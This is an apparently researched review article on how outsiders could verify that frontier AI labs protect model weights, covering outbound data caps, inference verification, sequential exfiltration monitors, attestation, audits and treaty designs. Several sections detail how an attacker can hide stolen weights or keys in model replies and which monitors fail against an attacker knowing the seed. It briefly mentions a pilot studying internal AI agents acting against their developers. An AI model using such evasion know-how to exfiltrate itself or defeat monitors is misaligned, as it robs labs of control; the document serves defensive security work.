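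An auditor could use such tests to estimate what share of thefts the log would reveal. She plants dummy weights, has a team try to steal them 20 times, and counts how many attempts the log reveals. If it reveals all 20, she can be 95% confident that it would reveal at least 86% of thefts of that kind. To be equally confident that it would reveal at least 95%, she would need 59 attempts without a miss. Few audits are likely to have the budget for that many realistic attempts, so there is reason to doubt a precise claim of high coverage.

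When an outside team tests whether it can copy the weights, the result applies only to the methods it tried. This is a serious limit because a state agency may have others. The tests also need to be unannounced, because a dishonest lab that knew the dates could make sure everything worked on those days. And a test by an outside team provides little evidence about whether the lab's own managers could make a copy, since they can avoid the logged system altogether.

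RAND also recommends honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has reason to use. If someone opens it, the lab knows that an intruder is looking. A honeypot that nobody touches is weak evidence that the weights have not been stolen, because a well-informed thief would ignore it. RAND reports that many experts consider honeypots ineffective.

The remaining evidence comes from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues count as three layers of verification that don't depend on the security of any chip. They consider whistleblowing and interviews relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, and whistleblowing close to ready for use. An employee can report something that no log contains, such as a backup that the lab left out of its declaration or an order to switch off logging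 before an audit. In almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Department of Defense report cited by RAND.

It is unclear how well this works. According to Baker and colleagues, the success of a whistleblower programme depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and the success of an interview depends on how well they lie. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the lab's cooperation, but other countries may not be able to check what they report. Employees also need a safe way to report what they know. RAND suggests that staff should know how to go outside the organisation, for example to the FBI, to report suspected access if a senior manager is involved. A whistleblower programme is most likely to work against a deception that requires many employees, and it may reveal nothing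 about one engineer who copied a file and told nobody.

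## Can limits and checks on outgoing data bound what could have been stolen?

Limits and checks on outgoing data can bound what could have been stolen through the connections that a lab measures. If the only link out of a data centre has carried 600 gigabytes since the weights arrived, nobody has sent 1 terabyte through it, regardless of what software they used or what the access logs missed. A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody recognises the theft, whereas a clean log is evidence only about the activity it covers.

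Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that this defence suits weights because the file is so large. Most other secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to send out without the transfer standing out. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a GPU with a single wire that can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day. Even an attacker with complete control of the GPU can't take more than that.

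### The Weight Enclave

Thiergart and colleagues build this idea into the SL5 draft standard. All SL5 work takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the **Weight Enclave** is an isolated zone that holds every system with direct access to the protected weights, including the systems used for training, fine-tuning and running the model. It is much larger than the enclave inside a processor, and the draft leaves open whether it is a rack, a room or a whole building. Only tested and signed code runs there, and researchers can't type in code and run it on the spot.

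Hardware at the zone's boundary limits how much data can leave. The draft treats this as a hard cap that still holds if the other defences fail or nobody notices an attempted theft. Weight Enclaves can't connect directly to one another, and any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft speculates that one exchange a day, carried by hand, might be enough.

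The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. They also suggest shrinking the outputs by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the zone, or by sending summaries in place of raw results. The protected model could also send out only an experiment's plan, which a less capable model outside would carry out. The draft doesn't yet give a figure for the cap and lists this as an open question.

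The assumption is easier to satisfy for internal research than for a public service. The SL5 network has no public-facing systems and is mainly intended for AI that does research inside the lab. A public service can't set its cap below what its customers need. According to a reply beneath Greenblatt's post, a lab's total outgoing data may well be about as large as the weights of its most capable model. If so, the cap alone would delay a thief only briefly.

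Compressing outgoing text would allow a lower cap on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) losslessly compressed chat text to about 9% of its size, using a language model tuned to the topic of the conversation. If a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day achieved the same compression, it could lower its cap to about 90 gigabytes a day, and sending out 1 terabyte would take 11 days instead of one.

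The same team tested a far stricter arrangement, in which the capable model sends only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model that writes the reply. Of the problems that the capable model had solved and the smaller one had failed, the smaller model solved 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones after receiving ten answers. On the easier benchmarks, most of the gain came from the smaller model questioning its own work. The arrangement might suit a very dangerous model with a few specialised uses, but it would be a poor substitute for ordinary service.

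### How long a theft would take

An attacker who sends raw weights over a monitored link is easy to spot. To avoid notice, he has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking replies, a practice known as steganography, and only part of each reply can carry hidden data. The time he needs is

```
time = size of weights / (outgoing data per day × fraction usable for hidden data)
```

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day:

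```
all of it usable:    1,000 GB / (1,000 GB × 1)      =   1 day
0.5% of it usable:   1,000 GB / (1,000 GB × 0.005)  = 200 days
```

The paper prints the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the theft takes one day only if the unit is gigabytes.

A slower theft gives the lab more time to discover it, and the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1%, a theft that takes one day has a 99% chance of going undetected, while one that takes 200 days has a 13% chance.

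The formula must use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, because Brown and colleagues found that thieves could compress weights 16-fold or more with little loss, which would cut 200 days to about 12. But the thief they consider can collect only the replies sent to accounts he controls, so a calculation based on the service's total traffic overstates his speed unless he controls a large share of the accounts. This gives labs a reason to check the identity of their heaviest users.

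### Replaying the model's replies

The 0.5% figure depends on **inference verification**, in which a trusted machine recomputes a model's replies to check that the serving machine sent what the model should have produced.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a **seed**, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Suppose that the model gives three options:

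```
cat   50%    picked if the random number is from 0.00 to 0.50
dog   30%    picked from 0.50 to 0.80
fox   20%    picked from 0.80 to 1.00
```

If the seed produces 0.62, the next token should be "dog". A trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation. If the serving machine sent "fox", something interfered with the choice of token.

Two uncompromised machines sometimes produce different outputs too. Computers round the result of each addition, and GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from the left, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Differences like this might move the boundary between "cat" and "dog" from 0.500 to 0.499. If the random number is 0.62, both machines still pick the same word, but if it is 0.4995,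 one picks "cat" and the other picks "dog".

The verifier therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain. Rinberg and colleagues found in experiments that rounding left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. They picked tokens by a different method from the one in this example, but the same reasoning applies.

This leads to a limit on how much data an attacker can hide, however clever he is. He can hide data only where the verifier would accept more than one token, and choosing between two acceptable tokens hides one bit. If the verifier would accept two tokens at 2 of every 100 positions and only one at the rest, 100 tokens can carry at most 2 hidden bits. If the attacker could choose every token freely, they could carry about 1,600.

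Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they estimated the usable fraction at below 0.5%, or about 0.08 bits per token. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. The researchers did not test frontier-size models.

The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as "< 10<sup>-2</sup>", or below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10<sup>-2</sup>%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's plots show the rate in percent and the abstract seems to be missing a percent sign. The rate applies to each token, so an honest reply of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01%, and is almost certain to have one at 1%.

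Checking a reply takes less compute than generating it. The reply already exists, so the verifier can process all its tokens in one pass, with roughly 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. The verifier can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, although the verifier still has to recognise it.

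The bound depends on several conditions:

- The verifier runs the right code and does not itself leak the weights.
- A secure log records every prompt, reply and seed, and no reply leaves without a matching request.
- The attacker can't predict which replies the verifier will check.
- The attacker can't influence the random numbers.
- Nothing leaks through side channels, such as the timing of replies.

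The paper is inconsistent about whether outside attackers can choose the seed for the random numbers. Its threat model allows this, but its detailed assumptions rule it out, and it advises labs not to let users set seeds. An auditor should insist on the stricter rule, because someone who controls the random numbers can steer the text without causing any mismatch.

These conditions are demanding but realistic against a hacker who has taken over the serving machines. A dishonest lab could break all of them, since it runs the verifier, keeps the log and supplies the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier in trusted hardware and recording replies in a Merkle tree, and both measures would also help an outside auditor. But the verifier needs its own copy of the weights, so the lab has one more machine to guard.

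### Adding up evidence over many replies

A patient attacker can alter so few tokens that no single reply looks suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines weak evidence from many replies.

Counting mismatches is not enough, because 41–87% of honest replies in the tests, depending on the model, contained at least one. The monitor also checks how close the choice between tokens was. On honest machines, mismatches occurred about 10–40% of the time when the two leading tokens were nearly tied, but less than 0.1% of the time when one was well ahead, so a mismatch in the second case is much more suspicious.

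The monitor keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose that 10% of honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch. In a simplified version of the method, each such reply multiplies the score by 5.5, and every other reply halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

```
0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1
```

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If he starts with £1 and can't go into debt, his chance of ever reaching £200 is at most 1 in 200, however long he plays. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If hidden data causes suspicious mismatches in half the replies, each pair of replies multiplies the score by about 2.75, so the score passes 200 after about 12 replies. The real monitor averages seven scores, each with a different definition of a close choice.

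For each model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest replies to set those definitions and another 125 to measure how often honest replies look suspicious. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 1%, even if the monitor runs indefinitely. Half of that 1% allows for random variation during monitoring, and half for an unrepresentative calibration sample. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of prompts, the model or the serving equipment changes. It also requires an honest server during calibration, because an intruder already present could make their interference look normal.

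The tests ran the monitor on streams of 250 replies against two attackers, one who doesn't know the seed and one who does. Knowing the seed lets an attacker work out which mismatches would look harmless.

| Model | Seed unknown: median replies before alarm | Seed known: highest rate tested, in hidden bits per token | Seed known: streams caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
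| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the attacker without the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms. It failed almost completely on two models against the attacker with the seed. At the lowest rates tested, around 0.01 bits per token or less, it caught that attacker in at most 5.6% of streams on any model. The researchers built the 1,000 streams for each test by redrawing from the same 250 replies, so a score of 100% is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 separate trials.

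Labs probably can't assume that an attacker lacks the seed. An attacker who controls the whole serving machine can read it, unless a separate, protected machine handles the random choices.

Both models on which the monitor failed are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Their honest mismatch rates were roughly three to four times those of the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but a lab would need to test the monitor on its own model and equipment.

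The study also tried a simpler alarm, which went off at the first token labeled "dangerous" under the rule from Rinberg and colleagues. This alarm missed every attack without the seed and went off on every honest stream used for comparison. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine flags from many tokens, so this didn't test a complete system. But the result shows why a low error rate per token isn't enough. Even a 0.01% rate would produce about five false flags in 50,000 tokens, and each model's honest test replies contained at least that many.

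### A key is much easier to steal than a model

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor missed an attacker who was hiding 0.0304 bits in each token. At that rate, he would need

```
for 1 TB of weights:   8 × 10^12 bits / 0.0304  =  2.6 × 10^14 tokens
for a 256-bit key:           256 bits / 0.0304  =  about 8,400 tokens
```

A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, would take nearly three years to send enough tokens to carry the weights, even if the attacker received every reply. Sending the key would take only about 30 replies of the length in the study.

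A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect a key either. At 100 gigabytes a day, a 256-bit key (32 bytes) could leave in less than a thousandth of a second. Even the arrangement that allows only ten yes-or-no answers per question would let the key out in 26 questions.

The serving machine must therefore be unable to read any key worth stealing. Backups need separate keys that the machine never receives, because a thief may already have copied an encrypted backup from a less protected system, as Rinberg and colleagues warn. The master key should already be in non-exportable storage, where the machine cannot read it.

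The data key is harder to protect, because it has to reach the enclave that runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip in a Weight Enclave to have its own secure key store, which the host computer can't access. The chip could then decrypt the weights itself, and the program that sends out replies would never handle the key.

### What an outsider could receive

A device that limits outgoing data does one simple job, so an auditor could review its software far more easily than a model server's. When the auditor sends a nonce, the device could return a signed report of its firmware and current limit. Someone would still have to inspect the cabling, because a limiter on an unused link would pass attestation while the data left by another route. The lab should also have to log every change to the limit, or an administrator could raise it for an hour and restore it unnoticed.

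The limiter could also count outgoing bytes and enter each day's total in a witnessed log. Suppose the limit is 20 gigabytes a day and the totals for 30 days add up to 600 gigabytes, all of it text that the lab subjects to inference verification. If at most 0.5% of that text can carry hidden data, no more than 3 gigabytes of the weights can have left through that link unnoticed. That is 0.3% of a 1-terabyte model, or about 5% of a copy compressed 16-fold. The auditor needs to add up the totals over the model's whole life, because at this rate a thief could collect the entire compressed copy in 625 days.

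This is stronger evidence than a log with no sign of theft, because it gives a maximum for how much data could have left. It is also less sensitive than an access log, and an auditable enclave could report only whether any day exceeded the limit.

Alarm records are harder to interpret, because a lab with no alarms may have switched the verifier off. A useful record would state how many replies the verifier checked, with what settings, and how the lab responded to each alarm. The SL5 draft requires regular exfiltration tests. An auditor could use these to try sending dummy data faster than the limit allows, or to slip altered replies into the traffic and see whether the verifier flags them.

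The lab owns the limiter, so it might be able to forge the limiter's reports, just as it might forge a server's. The auditor would want to seal the limiter or control it herself.

### Routes that the limit does not cover

The SL5 draft creates the largest exception because it has large transfers leave on physical media, and a single drive can hold a whole model. The lab can require two people to approve each drive and can log its contents and destination. But the byte count would not include data on an undeclared drive, whether an engineer filled it or managers handed it to a partner.

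Data centres have network links besides the one that carries replies to customers. Engineers connect remotely to maintain machines, backup systems copy files to other sites, and monitoring tools send out reports. Each of these links needs its own limit, and the auditor has to find them all. An attacker could also leak data through the timing of replies, which a byte counter would not detect.

Some losses, such as distillation, involve only genuine replies, which a replay matches perfectly. A replay would also match if the model revealed its weights in its normal output, a case Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude.

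The published tests also cover only text. Brown and colleagues consider services that send images, speech and video as well, which produce much more outgoing data and leave more room to hide weights in it. If a copy of the weights left before the lab installed the limiter, the limiter's totals won't include it.

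## What has been proposed for frontier developers, and how ready is it?

Attestation, witnessed logs and outbound limits each cover part of what an outsider wants to know about a lab's weights. Several groups have proposed plans for frontier developers that combine such techniques. The plans use similar technology but give the evidence to different people, from the lab's own security staff to a rival government.

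### A standard for the lab's own use

The SL5 draft standard comes from a non-profit task force that began work in March 2025. About 100 people from frontier labs, government security and data centre companies contribute to its technical work. Thiergart and colleagues thank security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force wants a frontier lab to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

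Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features. It consists of additions to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. Many other controls are still to come, so a lab can't yet use it as a complete checklist.

Each AI chip in a Weight Enclave must be able to prove its identity and firmware to a remote party. The stated purpose is to let someone check the chip before sending it sensitive data. The one-sentence logging requirement is that labs "implement continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging". It doesn't specify how often a chip must attest, what the log must contain, or whether anyone outside the lab receives the log heads.

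A lab could therefore comply with a log that it never shares outside the lab, which would help its security team but give an outsider little assurance. The draft also gives the lab's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, the authority to accredit its secure facilities. These choices are reasonable in a plan for keeping out spies, but they leave a large gap for someone who suspects the lab itself. Sending log heads to independent witnesses would close part of that gap with little extra work.

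### An auditor's report

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine frontier developers. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. RAND's security levels, which are easy to confuse with AALs, describe how strong an attacker a system can withstand. Auditors working at a high AAL could therefore conclude with great confidence that a lab's security is poor.

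AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for pilots with leading labs to change that.

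The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk, one of which includes model theft. Auditors would also examine models that a lab uses only internally, which matters because a lab's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released.

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks because labs change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when a condition no longer holds. Attestation could supply such a condition. Suppose an auditor reviewed a lab's key service in March and recorded its measurement. If the service attested with a different measurement in April, the finding would lapse until someone reviewed the new version.

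The lab's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, but most outsiders would see only a summary or a redacted version. Those outsiders would have to trust the auditor, whom the lab may be paying. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between labs and auditing firms, and looking for other ways to pay auditors.

### Evidence for a rival government

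A foreign state is unlikely to accept an auditor whom the lab or its government chose. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for international agreements, each of which should eventually be able to detect violations without the others. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use technology:

- **Chip features.** Security functions in the AI chips record traces of what the chips did, for confidential analysis.
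- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the work that the operator declared.
- **Analog sensors.** Instruments such as power meters estimate how much computing took place, while a separate, physically secured cluster reruns samples of the declared work.

Suppose a site's power readings imply 10,000 chip-days of computing in a month, but the declared work accounts for only 8,000. The operator would have to explain the other 2,000.

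Chip features could give the clearest view, but a state would have to trust the chips' suppliers. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing machines without waiting for new chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Unsolved problems include checking that a finished chip matches its published design, building small clusters that both sides can guard, and making server enclosures that resist tampering.

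In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya develops the network tap into a design for chips already in use. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, and presents the paper as a working draft, inviting corrections.

The design assumes that two rival states will never both trust a complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya therefore gives each side its own computers and makes them check each other:

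1. A tap on the link into a group of AI servers hashes all the traffic and sends out only the hashes. It has no programmable software for a hacker to alter.
2. A glass splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator the same output that the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a list of what it claims each part was.
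4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated computer room inside its own facility.
5. In that room, one computer that the operator trusts and another that the verifier trusts each compare the traffic with the hashes and rerun the claimed work. A short verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check. Signing keys and tamper-evident seals can add protection, but the design also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure nobody has bypassed a tap. Both sides can examine the splitters and one-way links, which contain no digital logic. An operator who extracted a chip's signing key, as in the attacks on Intel and AMD servers, would gain little here.

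Random checks can deter violations without catching every one. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would gain 10 units from a violation and lose 100 if exposed, any chance of detection above 10% is enough. This works only if the evidence of a violation is convincing. A hardware fault could also cause a failed check, so the two sides would need to agree on how to investigate failures without treating every fault as a breach of the treaty.

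The design is meant to verify what AI chips were used for, but it could also provide some evidence about theft. Cankaya wants nearly all traffic leaving the servers to be explainable by work that someone can rerun. If an operator sent a copy of the weights through a tapped link, the hashes would commit the operator to that transfer, and a random check might expose the theft. Like an outbound limit, the taps would miss earlier copies and any drive carried out.

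Cankaya wants the equipment to use parts already on sale, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and take weeks or months to deploy. These are ambitious requirements for a future system, not results from a working one. Cankaya leaves secure installation for later work, calls the paper's account of possible attackers under-developed, and asks readers whether it is feasible to explain all outgoing traffic, including remote logins and file transfers as well as model outputs.

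### A sealed module for the weights

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical hardware change: a **secure weight module** that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant device. It resembles the hardware security modules that hold encryption keys, except that it would have to contain a powerful AI chip.

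An ordinary enclave shares a machine with an operating system, drivers and other software, and a flaw in any of several components can expose the weights. The module would have none of that software, and its chip would support only the operations needed to run a model. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would carry them to the computing area without letting any program copy them out. Gekker and colleagues think such a simple device might also be easier to verify mathematically.

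An attestation from a genuine module could give an outsider stronger evidence than one from an ordinary server, which doesn't show whether the approved software can export the weights. If the design works and nobody has defeated its protection, the module's attestation would show that the weights were in a device that can't export them. The outsider would still have to trust the module's maker and whoever controls the keys used to load the weights. Gekker and colleagues consider control of those keys a policy question that designers need to settle early.

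The module in the main proposal would cover only finished models. A lab would still train the weights on other machines and could keep a copy there. The module also wouldn't prevent distillation, which Gekker and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

They cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against leading states would take 18 months to four years, and they say the complete module is several years from production. They suggest the module should slow a model by less than 10%.

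The plans compare as follows:

| Proposal | What an outsider would receive | Whom the outsider must trust | When it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Nothing specified in the logging requirement | The lab and the chipmaker | Target of 2028 or 2029 |
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | An auditor's report, often in summary | The auditor, and partly the lab's own statements | AAL-1 now; AAL-2 is a near-term goal |
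| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | A report that depends much less on the lab | The auditor and its technical tools | Not yet feasible |
| Six layers | Findings about declared and hidden computing | Different parties for each layer | People-based layers first; the rest need more research |
| MIRI design | Hashes and short verdicts | Its own computers, guards and inspectors | Untested; should take weeks or months to deploy |
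| Secure weight module | An attestation from the module | The module's maker and the holder of its keys | Several years away |

### How experts ranked the options

Gekker and colleagues also asked experts which work on AI security should come first. Interviews with five specialists helped produce an initial list of 60 projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then proposed more at a workshop. After the researchers merged duplicates, the participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.

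In the final ranking, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth, protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh, and the secure weight module eighth.

The scoring exaggerates small differences. The researchers converted a rating of 5 to 100 points, 4 to 10, 3 to 1, 2 to 0 and 1 to −10, and then took the average. Confidential computing scored 42.73, which is what eleven experts would produce if four of them gave it 5 and seven gave it 4:

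```
(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.7
```

If just one of those four had given confidential computing a 4 instead, its score would have been 34.5 and it would have dropped from fourth place to ninth, so its exact rank means little. The level of agreement is more informative. The experts differed less about confidential computing than about any of the other 19 projects in the published table.

Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of those 20 projects, while auditing protocols had the second highest. The score is a project's importance divided by the effort it needs, as estimated by seven other experts, and then by one more than the number of existing efforts. Nine existing efforts therefore cut a project's score to a tenth. Confidential computing's low score reflects how hard it is and how many people already work on it, not doubt among the experts about its value.

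The high score for auditing calls for more caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI labs. Two of them own shares in the company, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this and acknowledges that Irregular could profit if the paper's recommendations on auditing were adopted. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, the subject of several other recommendations. RAND gave the disclosures to independent reviewers and asked them to check the method and conclusions for bias.

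Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, also co-wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic. The disclosure's examples of recommendations that might benefit the company don't include confidential computing. The ranking is best read as a small, well-connected group's view of where to put effort, and it provides no evidence that any of the techniques work.

### What confidential mode costs

Labs would have a good reason to refuse confidential computing if its overhead were high. Asad and Grunseid measured that overhead on one server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs by running the same work with and without the confidential features of the CPU and GPUs.

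| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with well-tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running models with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large gap between good and bad configurations has a simple cause. The CPU controls a GPU by sending it a stream of small jobs. In confidential mode it has to send each one through an encrypted channel, which raises the cost per job from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The researchers wrote a test program that imitates a model generating text and sends 181 jobs at each step. Confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The extra cost of sending the jobs comes to

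```
181 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds
```

or more than half of the increase. When the program bundled all the jobs into one, a step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 without it, a difference of about 4%.

Bundling helps less with training, where the GPUs constantly exchange large amounts of data over links that confidential mode encrypts. The 10–13% figure may also be a poor guide to frontier training, which uses thousands of GPUs across many machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines or how long attestation and start-up take.

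Both researchers work for Confidential AI, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but they changed only the confidential features between runs and they report bad results as well as good. A lab would now struggle to argue that confidential mode is too slow for serving a finished model. It could more reasonably object to the engineering work. Confidential mode disables some of NVIDIA's tools for diagnosing slow programs, and Gekker and colleagues say the obstacles to real use include managing keys at scale and investigating incidents without looking inside an enclave.

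### What labs and cloud companies offer today

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented a prototype that uses a TPM to produce signed evidence tying a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. The prototype handled only fine-tuning, ran on Microsoft's cloud, and had not had an outside audit. PAL\*M, the 2026 system described earlier, covers many more stages of a model's life, but it is also a research project.

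Commercial services lag behind. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use, relying on companies' documentation from May 2026. It covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in detail, and Amazon's Bedrock more briefly. None of them let customers verify that a model's answer came from an attested enclave. Google and Amazon rent enclaves to customers who bring their own software, but they had not connected this technology to their model services. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference.

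Ansari estimates that such a service is two to three years away, and blames the wait more on the companies' product decisions than on missing technology. The estimate is one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave the same rating on five.

The survey could also have missed relevant work. A lab may use enclaves internally without documenting them. Ansari also left out Microsoft's Azure and Cohere. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to production on Azure, and they mention a similar effort by Amazon and Anthropic. Cohere already gives customers attestations from its enclaves.

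Attested answers would still cover only one server at a time. To support wider claims about its weights, a lab would also have to give outsiders a list of its machines and the log heads from its key service.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in Ansari rely on technology that companies already use, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each mechanism, and rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the hardware itself. This fits the results on forged attestation reports, and it means a service good enough for a business customer could still be useless for a treaty.

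The security evidence labs publish is mostly the conclusions of human auditors. For example, Anthropic's website lists certificates under standards such as SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, according to Ansari. These indicate that an auditor has examined the company's general security controls, but they don't give outsiders anything to recompute.

### People inside the lab

Labs have been more willing to give outsiders access than to publish machine-generated evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents inside the labs might act against their developers' intentions (misalignment), which is a separate question from whether a spy could steal the weights.

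Other outside testing has also focused on models. OpenAI arranged external assessments of GPT-5's autonomy, capacity for deception, and ability to help with laboratory work or cyberattacks. Such tests can show why a model would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it, but they don't measure how well the lab guards it.

One exercise came closer to testing the security of the lab itself. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Attestation would not have revealed these vulnerabilities if the systems were running exactly the software Anthropic had approved.

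Both companies have since made longer arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An outsider who wants evidence about weight security would need to check whether an assessor's scope includes the key service, the backups and the access logs, because an assessor who studies only a model's behaviour may not learn whether the weights are safe.

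Gekker and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor, and others visit periodically.

A person inside a lab can investigate things that no chip measures. She can ask an engineer why a backup exists and follow up if the answer is odd, notice a rack of servers that is missing from the inventory, or question whether a program needs its export function. But she can't read every log entry or see what firmware a chip is running, and she has to rely on records for anything that happened before she arrived. Giving her wide access also adds one more person a foreign agency could bribe or impersonate.

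Software can check all 31,000 key releases in a month and detect a changed measurement at the next attestation. It can do both in an enclave without showing the records to anyone. It can't find a server that nobody connected to it or tell whether the stated purpose of a key release was true.

The two approaches would work better together. An embedded assessor could receive log heads as they are issued, choose the reference values and attend the ceremony that creates the master key. The machine evidence would then go to someone the lab doesn't control. The assessor could also use the log to check events from before she arrived, if witnesses had signed the log heads at the time.

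### What regulators could accept as proof

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all cover information security, but a duty to protect weights doesn't by itself specify how a lab must prove it has protected them. Gekker and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed procedure for auditing AI security. Without one, regulators lack a way to evaluate compliance, and labs can't demonstrate it.

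A regulator could begin with narrow claims that attestation and logs can already support fairly well. For example, it could ask a lab to send daily log heads from its key-management service to independent witnesses, or to have its declared servers attest to a verifier the regulator runs. The evidence would be most useful against theft and careless mistakes. Where the lab owns the hardware, the regulator would also need inspections.

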